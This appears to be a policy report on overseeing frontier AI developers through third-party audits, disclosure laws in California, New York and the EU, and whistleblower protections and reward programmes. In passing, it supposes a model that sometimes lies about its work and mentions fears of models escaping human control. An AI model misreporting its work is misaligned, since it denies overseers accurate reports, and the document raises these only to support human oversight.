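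The second exception is harder to avoid, because no law can create qualified evaluators. It also weakens the requirement most when evaluators are scarce, as they are now. A developer that offers too little time or money may find that no good evaluator is available, and whether that excuses it will depend on what "reasonable efforts" means.

The code is more specific than most rules about what evaluators should see. Its examples of "adequate" access include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Such access would address much of the criticism of black-box testing. But the examples don't guarantee any of it, so a developer can still argue that evaluators need less for a particular model.

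### Disclosure in California and New York

New York State came close to requiring audits of frontier developers. The original version of its RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine their safety protocols. Developers would also have had to publish a redacted summary of the audit and send it to the state's homeland security division (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

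Lawmakers removed that duty when they aligned the RAISE Act with SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers releasing a new frontier model will have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far third-party evaluators took part, Cooley writes in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The two states require identical transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

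A duty to disclose how far evaluators took part doesn't require a developer to use any. A developer that hired no evaluators can comply by saying so, and one that gave an evaluator three days with the public product can comply by describing this accurately. The evaluator doesn't have to reach a conclusion, and the developer doesn't have to give the evaluator access or publish what the evaluator wrote.

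MultiState reports in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* that California's expert group had recommended third-party audits, and it expects campaigners to keep pressing for them. The federal bills that would require an audit are still pending.

Disclosure may do some good in the meantime. A company that has to report no evaluators when a rival lists four will probably be somewhat embarrassed, and journalists can compare the answers. But this works only on companies that care about looking careful, which are also the most likely to hire evaluators anyway.

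### Why some mandates produced more than paperwork

The European platform audits have been more useful than New York's bias audits, mainly because EU law has auditors examine broader questions and gives them a right to the evidence. FTI's negative opinions on X are public, and no bias audit in New York has been as consequential. Four differences between the laws seem to matter.

| | Standard | Publication | Who checks | Auditor's access |
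|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | A formula with no pass mark | A summary on the employer's website | The city, which relied on complaints | Not defined |
| Digital Services Act | Legal duties, some with benchmarks that platforms set | The audit report, minus confidential parts | The European Commission | A legal right to relevant data and premises |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risk, with levels of acceptable risk that the developer defines | Full reports go to the Commission; the public may get summaries | The Commission's AI Office | "Adequate", with examples |
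| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | None for outside assessment | How far evaluators took part | State officials, who have no audit to check | None guaranteed |

A standard needs a pass mark as well as a method of measurement. Auditors in New York had no pass mark, so they had no basis for failing a tool. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor still declared tools to have "passed" when it lacked demographic data on most applicants. Nobody can yet set a pass mark for the danger of a frontier model with much confidence, but lawmakers could start with questions that have clearer answers, such as whether the company ran the tests it described.

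A published audit may not stay public if the company controls the only copy. Several employers or auditors in New York posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old one. Gerchick and colleagues could find a later audit for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. They recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would keep them all on a public website in a standard format. This would cost little and stop employers from quietly withdrawing a report. An employer could still withhold an unfavourable audit from the agency, so the agency would also need to know who had commissioned one, which auditors could report directly.

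The evidence is strongest for having someone re-check the work. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in documents where the city had found one, and auditors in Gujarat reported far more truthfully under a system that included random re-checks. Access to data also matters, but Europe's platform auditors had a legal right to it and still avoided the hardest questions. They probably needed the Commission to explain how it interprets the law, and some assurance that they wouldn't lose the client for giving a negative opinion.

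New York State's new office for frontier AI, which can make rules, could start checking developers' reports without an audit mandate. When a developer reports that outside evaluators took part in its risk assessment, the office could ask those evaluators whether the developer described their role accurately.

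## What do whistleblowers reveal that audits miss?

Employees often learn about problems that auditors haven't thought to ask about. Suppose a researcher at an AI company writes in a draft report that a new model sometimes lies about its work, and a manager tells the researcher to delete the sentence. An auditor who reads the finished report will find nothing wrong. The auditor could ask for earlier drafts but would need a reason to, while the people involved already know about the deletion. Employees may also remember spoken warnings that nobody answered.

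Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, point out that employees have an advantage in exposing fraud because they gather evidence through their normal work, while lawyers and securities regulators have to search for it. One of their examples is the power company Northeast Utilities, where an employee encountered management's misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards.

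### Who exposed fraud at large American companies

Dyck and colleagues started with lawsuits that shareholders brought against American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They removed cases that looked frivolous, which left 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004. Nearly all of these lawsuits ended in a settlement with no admission of guilt, so some may have involved mistakes or gross negligence rather than fraud. They read about 800 news articles on each case to work out who first revealed it.

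The study excludes cases that the company itself revealed, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Outsiders or individual employees exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| The press | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |

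Employees exposed more cases than any other group, but still only about one in six. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the press's share rose to almost a quarter and the auditors' share fell to 7 per cent.

These shares credit only whoever started each scandal. The press called Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, the Enron whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporting started the scandal. They also admit that employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and short sellers, so the true share for employees could be higher than 17 per cent.

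The share for auditors rose from 6 per cent to 24 per cent after the scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, when a new professional standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud. The early figure was therefore low partly because auditors did not see detecting fraud as much of their job. It may also have been low because auditors who exposed a fraud often lost the client. Half of them did so within about a year, while auditors of large companies in general lost about 5 per cent of their clients a year. Some of that gap is probably due to the upheaval that follows any fraud.

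Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's new protection for employees changed how often employees exposed fraud. Their sample ends only two years after the Act, so this is weak evidence that the protection failed.

### Tips and audits in ordinary workplace fraud

More recent figures come from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. It covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, all investigated by ACFE members. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of the frauds, internal audits 15 per cent, managers' routine reviews 13 per cent and external audits no more than 3 per cent.

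Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, according to ACFE, and customers and vendors supplied most of the rest. Employee tips therefore exposed roughly 24 per cent of all the frauds, more than internal and external audits combined.

External audits are still useful. Most of these frauds were thefts from the employer, such as false invoices and inflated expense claims. An external auditor's job is to examine financial statements, and only about 6 per cent of the frauds involved false ones. A $50,000 expenses fraud at a large company may be too small for the auditor to look for. The frauds that external auditors did catch had a median loss more than twice that of frauds exposed by tips.

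Organisations with a formal reporting channel discovered frauds sooner and had a median loss of $100,000 per fraud, against $150,000 for those without one. Some of this difference may be because well-run organisations are more likely to set up such channels. Many whistleblowers don't use the formal channel. Among those who told a person directly, the largest group, 32 per cent, went to their immediate supervisor, who might be involved in the problem or have no power to fix it.

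### What fraud statistics can't tell us about AI

A count of detected frauds leaves out every fraud that an audit prevented. Suppose 100 managers are tempted to falsify their accounts, and 80 decide against it because an auditor will check the accounts. The other 20 go ahead, and employees expose eight of the frauds while the auditor catches one. In a study of detected frauds, employees would account for eight times as many cases as the auditor, although the audit had prevented 80 frauds. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't measure prevention and also leave out frauds that nobody caught.

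Fear of whistleblowers can also deter people, so the comparison isn't biased in only one direction. But managers know when an audit is coming, which probably makes audits the stronger deterrent where the auditor is competent.

AI risk also differs from fraud in ways that matter for whistleblowers. Someone who falsifies an invoice usually knows it is false, and a colleague who finds it can usually tell. At an AI company, everyone may sincerely believe that a model is safe when it isn't. Employees then have no secret to reveal, and a skilled outside tester has a better chance of finding the problem. Fraud also leaves a financial loss that investigators can measure afterwards, whereas an employee who warns about a dangerous model may be describing harm that has not happened and may never happen.

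The fraud evidence is therefore most relevant to concealment and broken promises, such as a company hiding a bad test result or skipping a review it had promised. It is much less relevant to whether a model is dangerous.

### Thirty whistleblowers in fifteen industries

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews and news reports. Where evidence was missing, they gave a range.

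The typical whistleblower was in their forties, well educated and doing well at a large organisation. At least 90 per cent worked for the organisation they reported, and at least a third were executives. In 80 per cent of cases the wrongdoing was still going on. It typically lasted about three years, which gave insiders plenty of time to notice it.

In at least 87 per cent of the cases Beri and Baker studied, whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Money played a part in 27 per cent of cases, and a grudge in at least 33 per cent. People have reason to describe their own motives as noble, so Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. Their finding agrees with an earlier study of whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry, who most often gave integrity, justice and altruism as their motives even though they stood to receive large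 rewards.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation. By their last report, at least 83 per cent had gone outside it. This suggests that many whistleblowers go outside after their internal reports lead to no action, and that a company may avoid an external disclosure by responding properly to the first report.

Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Their employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 per cent, and at least 13 per cent received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent, though it helped 17 to 30 per cent. Outcomes were worse for named employees in the study by Dyck and colleagues, 82 per cent of whom said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Many of them said they wouldn't blow the whistle again.

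The sample has serious limits, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It contains only thirty cases, all of which became famous. Only 13 per cent of these whistleblowers sought anonymity, for example, but people who stay anonymous rarely end up on a list of notable whistleblowers. The sample also leaves out people who kept quiet and people whose reports achieved nothing. It is good evidence about what whistleblowers go through, but it can't show why some employees speak up and others don't.

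Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive reports about AI companies. The office would pay rewards, accept anonymous reports and have enough staff to investigate them. The law would forbid retaliation, and the office would offer witness protection to people who faced threats of violence. It would also advise employees who aren't sure whether something they saw breaks a rule. This advice seems especially useful in AI, where the rules are new and an engineer may not know whether they apply.

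### An employee's decision as an inequality

A simple inequality shows how these measures would affect someone deciding whether to report. Let *p* be the chance that an official believes the report and acts on it, *R* the reward if that happens, and *L* the pay and equity the employee expects to lose. Since most whistleblowers have moral motives, let *V* be the value the employee places on stopping the danger, expressed in money. The employee should report if:

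*p* × (*R* + *V*) > *L*

Employees of AI companies can have a lot to lose. In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

In an illustrative example, an employee has $2 million in equity and a salary of $500,000. If they report a problem, they have a 50 per cent chance of losing the equity and a year's pay, so the expected loss is $1.25 million. There is a 20 per cent chance that the report leads to action, in which case the company pays a $10 million fine and the employee receives 30 per cent of it, or $3 million.

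| Conditions | Chance of action | Expected loss | Reward | Value the employee must place on stopping the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or protection | 20% | $1.25 million | None | More than $6.25 million |
| Reward only | 20% | $1.25 million | $3 million | More than $3.25 million |
| Protection that halves the chance of retaliation | 20% | $0.625 million | None | More than $3.125 million |
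| Reward and protection | 20% | $0.625 million | $3 million | More than $125,000 |
| Reward, and an office that acts more often | 50% | $1.25 million | $3 million | Nothing |

In this example, the reward and the protection each cut the required moral commitment by about half, and together they nearly remove it. Raising the chance that someone acts on the report to 50 per cent has an even larger effect when there is a reward, because the employee is then more likely to receive it. This fits Beri and Baker's finding that at least 40 per cent of their whistleblowers were put off by doubt that anyone would act, about as many as feared retaliation.

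The inequality leaves out timing, since retaliation can come within days and a reward years later, if at all. It also leaves out the loss of friends, which matters in an industry where many people know each other. Fear of social consequences was a deterrent in at least 47 per cent of the cases. But keeping quiet can also harm someone who is already involved. Dyck and colleagues think that for many employees, avoiding legal liability for the fraud mattered more than any reward.

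### Does paying whistleblowers work?

The strongest evidence from real cases comes from healthcare. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government between 15 and 30 per cent of the money it recovers, and healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, but only 14 per cent in other industries. The difference remained after they adjusted for other industry characteristics. Successful claimants in their sample received an average of $46.7 million.

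This is fairly convincing, though healthcare may differ from other industries in ways the economists couldn't measure. Experiments give similar results. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, but found conflicting evidence on whether payment weakens their moral reasons for reporting.

The best-known reward programme is the SEC's, which Congress authorised in 2010. A whistleblower whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million receives 10 to 30 per cent of what the SEC collects. Beri and Baker credit the programme with more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, although nobody knows how many of the cases the SEC would have found without it.

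Few people who send the SEC a tip are ever paid. According to the agency's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it received about 27,000 tips that year and made awards to 48 people, worth just over $60 million in total. It refused awards to 275 others. The awards mostly relate to tips from earlier years, so these figures don't give the exact odds of receiving one. One successful whistleblower received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money from the offender when it approved the award.

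The total also varies widely from year to year. It was $600 million in fiscal 2023 and $255 million in 2024, according to WNN's *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, reports a total of more than $158 million, shared among 65 awards, for the year to September 2026. Smoak, whose law firm represents whistleblowers, considers the agency less generous than it used to be.

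Rewards also depend on how much the regulator collects from offenders. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports about $1.1 billion in monetary relief from 348 SEC enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, after a continued decline. The problem would be worse for an AI employee. If a company's conduct is dangerous but legal, there is no fine to share, and if the maximum fine is small, 30 per cent of it won't make up for lost equity. Beri and Baker therefore want penalties large enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law, and they would consider giving AI whistleblowers more than 30 per cent.

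The common worry that rewards will attract false reports has some basis, since two people sent the SEC about 12,000 of its tips in fiscal 2025. Beri and Baker reply that false reports do little harm to honest companies if the reports fail. This is right about penalties, but it understates how much staff time false reports take up. They note elsewhere that the SEC programme had only 30 to 50 staff, which critics considered far too few. The SEC can permanently bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five claimants in fiscal 2025.

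Rewards can also interfere with audits. An auditor who could earn millions by taking a finding to the government might be tempted to hold it back from the company. Beri and Baker suggest that auditors and others who already have strong reasons to find and report wrongdoing might not need the full reward. They also warn that AI companies might use a very generous programme as an excuse to resist audits. Introducing rewards gradually might avoid this, though it would leave the first whistleblowers with the least support.

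### Two departures in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. In the few weeks before, she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies.

Sayidali and colleagues, who are campaigning for stronger legal protection, treat the dismissal as part of a pattern at AI companies, though they concede that almost nobody can prove it was retaliation. The timing is suspicious, but an employee who has raised a real concern can also have committed misconduct. The campaigners also worry about what her former colleagues will conclude from the dismissal. Even if OpenAI's account is true, other employees may now expect to lose more by speaking up.

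The case also shows that an executive can have information that a model test would miss. An outside evaluator could have tested the product and reported how often it produced harmful answers without learning that a senior member of the safety staff opposed the launch, or how her managers responded. An auditor with access to emails and personnel files could compare the dates of her objections with the start of the disciplinary complaint, and check whether the company had treated similar complaints in the same way. That would give outsiders better evidence than two conflicting statements.

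An Anthropic researcher's resignation in 2026 reportedly spurred Senate negotiations over AI legislation. If so, it had more political effect than most audit reports. Lawmakers may find it easier to understand a person giving up a well-paid job than a dispute over benchmark scores.

But a resignation shows the public how strongly someone feels without, by itself, giving them evidence they can check. Someone who has left can no longer look up a document or find out whether the company fixed the problem. At least 77 per cent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report while still employed. An investigator would usually prefer to hear from a current employee, who can still say which records exist and where to find them.

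### Where whistleblowing fails

Honest employees can still be wrong. An engineer might see a model give detailed answers about making a weapon and conclude that the company is about to release something dangerous, without knowing that another team had switched off the safeguards for a test. Such mistakes are likely to be more common when a company restricts more information for security reasons. An auditor who could speak to both teams might quickly clear up the misunderstanding.

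Some reports are self-serving. An employee who expects to be dismissed may raise a safety concern to make the dismissal look like retaliation, and one who has lost an argument about research may describe the other side as reckless. But a bad motive doesn't make a report false, so investigators do better to check the evidence than to judge the person. At least a third of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seem to have had a grudge, yet all of them appear on lists of people who exposed notable wrongdoing.

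A report can also increase the danger it describes. Proof that a model helps with biological weapons might include the model's instructions for making one, and proof of poor security might help a thief. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes programmes in which staff report privately on a narrow set of subjects. The office that receives the reports would need secure computers and people who understand the science. A newspaper may have neither, which is a good reason to make the official route work well enough that employees don't feel they have to go to the press.

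The greatest weakness of whistleblowing is that somebody has to come forward. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the few almost ready-to-use ways to check on AI developers, since the programmes need no new technology. But they call the programmes' effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

Someone is more likely to report a hidden test result when more people know about it. In a rough calculation, if 20 people know and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. If only three people know, the chance is 14 per cent. The real figures could be lower, because colleagues influence each other and each may wait for someone else to speak first. A company that wants to hide a result can also reduce the chance by telling only the three people it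 trusts most.

Silence from employees is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. An auditor's report of finding no problem is stronger evidence, because the auditor looked for one. There may also be fewer human witnesses as AI companies hand more of their research to AI agents. A test that a team of ten once ran and discussed over lunch might soon involve one employee and a few hundred agents.

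## Which reports by AI employees are protected?

American employees usually have some protection against dismissal if they report that their company is breaking the law, but much less if they report that it is lawfully building something dangerous. This gap matters more in AI than in most industries because lawmakers haven't yet forbidden many of the things that worry AI researchers. For example, no federal law limits how dangerous a model may be, so a company that trains a very dangerous one may not have broken any rule that an employee could cite.

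The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of dangers as well as crimes, but only for government employees, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. Staff of private companies have to rely on statutes about particular kinds of wrongdoing. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, AI employees can sometimes use the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law behind the SEC's whistleblower rewards, if their company broke securities law in how it marketed its technology or raised money. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, describe employees having to make safety concerns somehow relevant to the SEC. This might work if a company told investors that a model was safe when it knew otherwise, but not if it was honest with them about a dangerous model. The employee also has to report to the SEC, because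 the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that Dodd-Frank doesn't protect people who report only to their managers.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, as Daniel Kokotajlo did, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

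OpenAI backed down within days. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. OpenAI then told former employees that their equity was safe and released them from the promise, unless the promise also bound the company. Altman's statement may well be true, but a threat like this can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them anonymous, published an open letter on the dangers of advanced AI, known as the "Right to Warn" letter. They objected that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law did not solve the problem because "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) quotes this last passage in its history of the dispute.

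The signatories asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to silence criticism about risk, and to tolerate open criticism generally. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Their most controversial request was that companies not punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after every other route has failed.

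A separate complaint to the SEC that summer alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* reports that OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* says that people had sometimes seen whistleblower laws as a Democratic, pro-labour cause, and that the OpenAI contracts helped interest conservatives in them.

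### What counts as a "substantial and specific danger"

Most proposals to close the gap borrow a phrase from the law on federal employees, which protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Courts have interpreted those words for decades. One case concerned Teresa Chambers, who lost her job as chief of the US Park Police after telling a newspaper that her force had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. A federal appeals court said in 2008 that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and what kind of harm it would be, and Chambers eventually got her job back.

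An AI employee who warns that advanced models may one day escape human control would probably fail this test, because the harm is too distant and too vague. An employee who reports, three weeks before a model's release, that it gives a beginner working instructions for making a pathogen would have a much better chance of passing. The test therefore favours people with evidence about one system over people with a general fear about the technology, which seems sensible.

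### California's SB 53

California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, which protects employees who report a violation of federal, state or local law to a government agency or within their company. In 2025 an expert group convened by the governor published a draft report on frontier AI that discussed whistleblowers but did not mention this law. LawAI pointed out the omission in its comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025). LawAI also asked for a designated government hotline or office, and thought that handling reports well might matter even more than protection from retaliation.

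SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, adds protection for "covered employees" of frontier developers, meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a "catastrophic risk".

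The second ground covers lawful conduct, so California has closed part of the gap. But SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a safety researcher thinks that a model running hospital pharmacies could poison 40 patients, the danger is too small to meet this definition. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face and warned a government body. The break-in seems to have fallen far below SB 53's threshold, so to be protected on this ground, the employee would have needed good reason to fear something much worse.

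An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court to stop it while the case continues, and recover legal fees. The employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An early version covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* calls the final law a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. "Illusion" is too harsh a word for the protection that safety researchers do get. But limiting protection to people with safety jobs is hard to defend, since employees are useful witnesses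 largely because they come across problems while doing other work.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a developer that ignores its framework is breaking state law. Any employee can report that under section 1102.5, including an engineer outside the safety team. Such an engineer in California is therefore better protected when reporting a breach of the framework than when reporting a danger the framework doesn't cover.

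### New York's general law

New York protects private-sector employees in any industry who report dangers to the public, even when their employer has broken no law. Until January 2022, employees generally had to show both an actual violation of law and a danger to the public. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law now protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer's activity either breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, regardless of how many deaths it could cause.

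The law covers current and former employees and many independent contractors. They may report to a supervisor or a public body, but must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to the government. They can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious. Someone who wins a case can get their job back, lost pay, legal fees and, if the retaliation was malicious or wilful, punitive damages.

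New York's law covers more AI dangers, and more of the people who might notice them, than California's, even though only California's was written for AI. But New York's law doesn't provide an office with any expertise in AI, and engineers in San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters, can't normally rely on New York employment law.

### The European directive and the AI Office

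The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees and job applicants, among others. But it covers only reports about breaches of EU law in certain areas, which include the AI Act from 2 August 2026. To be protected, a whistleblower must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it.

Whistleblowers may use the company's own channel or go straight to an authority. They may also go public if reporting through those channels doesn't lead to action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest. Once a whistleblower shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. The exact remedies depend on national law.

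The directive may protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no rule, because it defines a breach broadly. The definition includes conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules, and breaches that are very likely but haven't happened yet. An employee could argue that releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards would violate the developer's duty under the AI Act to reduce systemic risks. The argument is weaker for a model that the company uses only internally, because most of the Act's duties concern models on the European market.

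Since November 2025, people have been able to report AI Act violations directly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Its online channel is encrypted, allows anonymous reports and lets staff ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. An engineer in San Francisco could use it too, but would probably find it very hard to enforce a European protection against an American employer.

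### The bills before Congress

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors in any industry, so a bank's engineers would have the same protection as OpenAI's. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five senators from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House.

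A covered person could report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art technology, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. They could tell a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, or someone in the company with authority over them or the problem.

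The employee would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary did not decide within 180 days, the employee could sue and have a jury hear the case. An employee who won would get their job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

LawAI considers the protection for reports of danger the bill's most important feature, but the words "failure to appropriately respond" could weaken that protection. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that an employee might have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so an employer could claim that almost any action it took was enough. The objection is a good one, although Gitau and colleagues support the bill and work for groups that campaign for AI whistleblowers.

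The wording is a particular problem for the first person to notice a danger. Suppose an engineer discovers one, tells a manager and is fired the same day. The company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond when the engineer spoke, because nobody else knew about the danger. A court might well reject that argument, especially as the bill protects reasonable mistakes, but an engineer deciding whether to speak can't be sure it would. Deleting the requirement that the company failed to respond would remove this doubt.

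Gitau and colleagues also want Congress to protect people who are not on a developer's payroll. Many evaluators test models under partnerships between their own organisation and the developer, so they are neither employees nor contractors of the developer. Whistleblowers have lost cases before because of narrow definitions of who is covered. In 2010 Grassley and another senator complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary.

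Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed in June 2026 that the bill had not moved since its referral to a Senate committee in May 2025. Twenty-two groups have urged the committee's chairman to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons then tried to add nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill. They submitted their amendment on 24 June, and it was "ordered to lie on the table", which means that senators had not yet considered it but could do so later (Congressional Record, 2026). On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the final text, which negotiators had based on the committee's own version and one that the House passed in July. The committee had finished its version eight days before Grassley and Coons submitted their amendment, so their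 protections could reach the final text only through the House version or the negotiators.

A third proposal is part of a much larger bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June. One subtitle covers transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues credit all three federal proposals with accepting a reasonable belief as grounds for a report, protecting reports inside and outside the company, and banning forced arbitration.

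For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the new standards. This could remove SB 53's whistleblower rules, so Californian employees would gain only if the federal replacement were at least as strong. New York's section 740 would probably survive because it is a general employment law.

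The draft's sponsors said they would revise it before introducing it. By August one of them, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

### One engineer under each law

Suppose an engineer who trains models and has no safety duties believes that an unreleased model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. The company has followed its safety framework and broken no law. The engineer tells a manager, who disagrees and takes no action. For each law in the table, the engineer works somewhere that law applies.

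| Law or proposal | Does it cover the engineer? | Does the danger count? | Whom may the engineer tell? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law today | Only for particular kinds of wrongdoing | No, unless the company also misled investors | The SEC, about a securities violation | Not protected |
| California's SB 53 | No, because the engineer has no safety duties | Yes, since a biological weapon could harm more than 50 people | The attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people in the company | Not protected, though a safety researcher probably would be |
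| New York's section 740 | Yes | Yes, if it is substantial and specific | A supervisor, then a public body | Probably protected |
| EU directive and AI Act | Yes | Only if it amounts to an actual or likely breach of EU law | The company, a national authority or the AI Office | Uncertain, but stronger if a European release is near |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and the similar defence amendment | Yes | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | A manager, a regulator, the attorney general or Congress | Probably protected if it became law |
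| Great American AI Act draft | It is meant to cover AI employees | The wording may still change | People inside and outside the company | No protection unless Congress passes it |

None of the American laws or bills clearly protects the engineer for telling a journalist. Gitau and colleagues would allow this if official channels had failed or were clearly futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. The European directive already has a similar rule.

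The engineer should also check the company's framework before reporting. If the company skipped even one test that the framework requires, section 1102.5 could protect an engineer in California who isn't protected by SB 53's danger clause.

### What makes a channel usable

An employee who is legally protected can still spend several years in court, so many will want to report without giving their name. Anonymity is hard to keep at an AI company, where perhaps only three people know about a test result. A secure message box like the AI Office's helps because the recipient can ask questions later, so the sender doesn't have to put every identifying detail in the first report. SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, while the AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no provision on anonymity.

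Employees may also need advice before they decide whether to report. An engineer might not know whether a worrying result is dangerous or merely odd, and asking a colleague could reveal the engineer's concern. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at frontier companies, runs a service called Third Opinion that lets employees question independent experts anonymously and without revealing confidential information. This should prevent some mistaken reports and give employees with a real problem more confidence, though experts who can't see the confidential details may not be able to answer the hardest questions.

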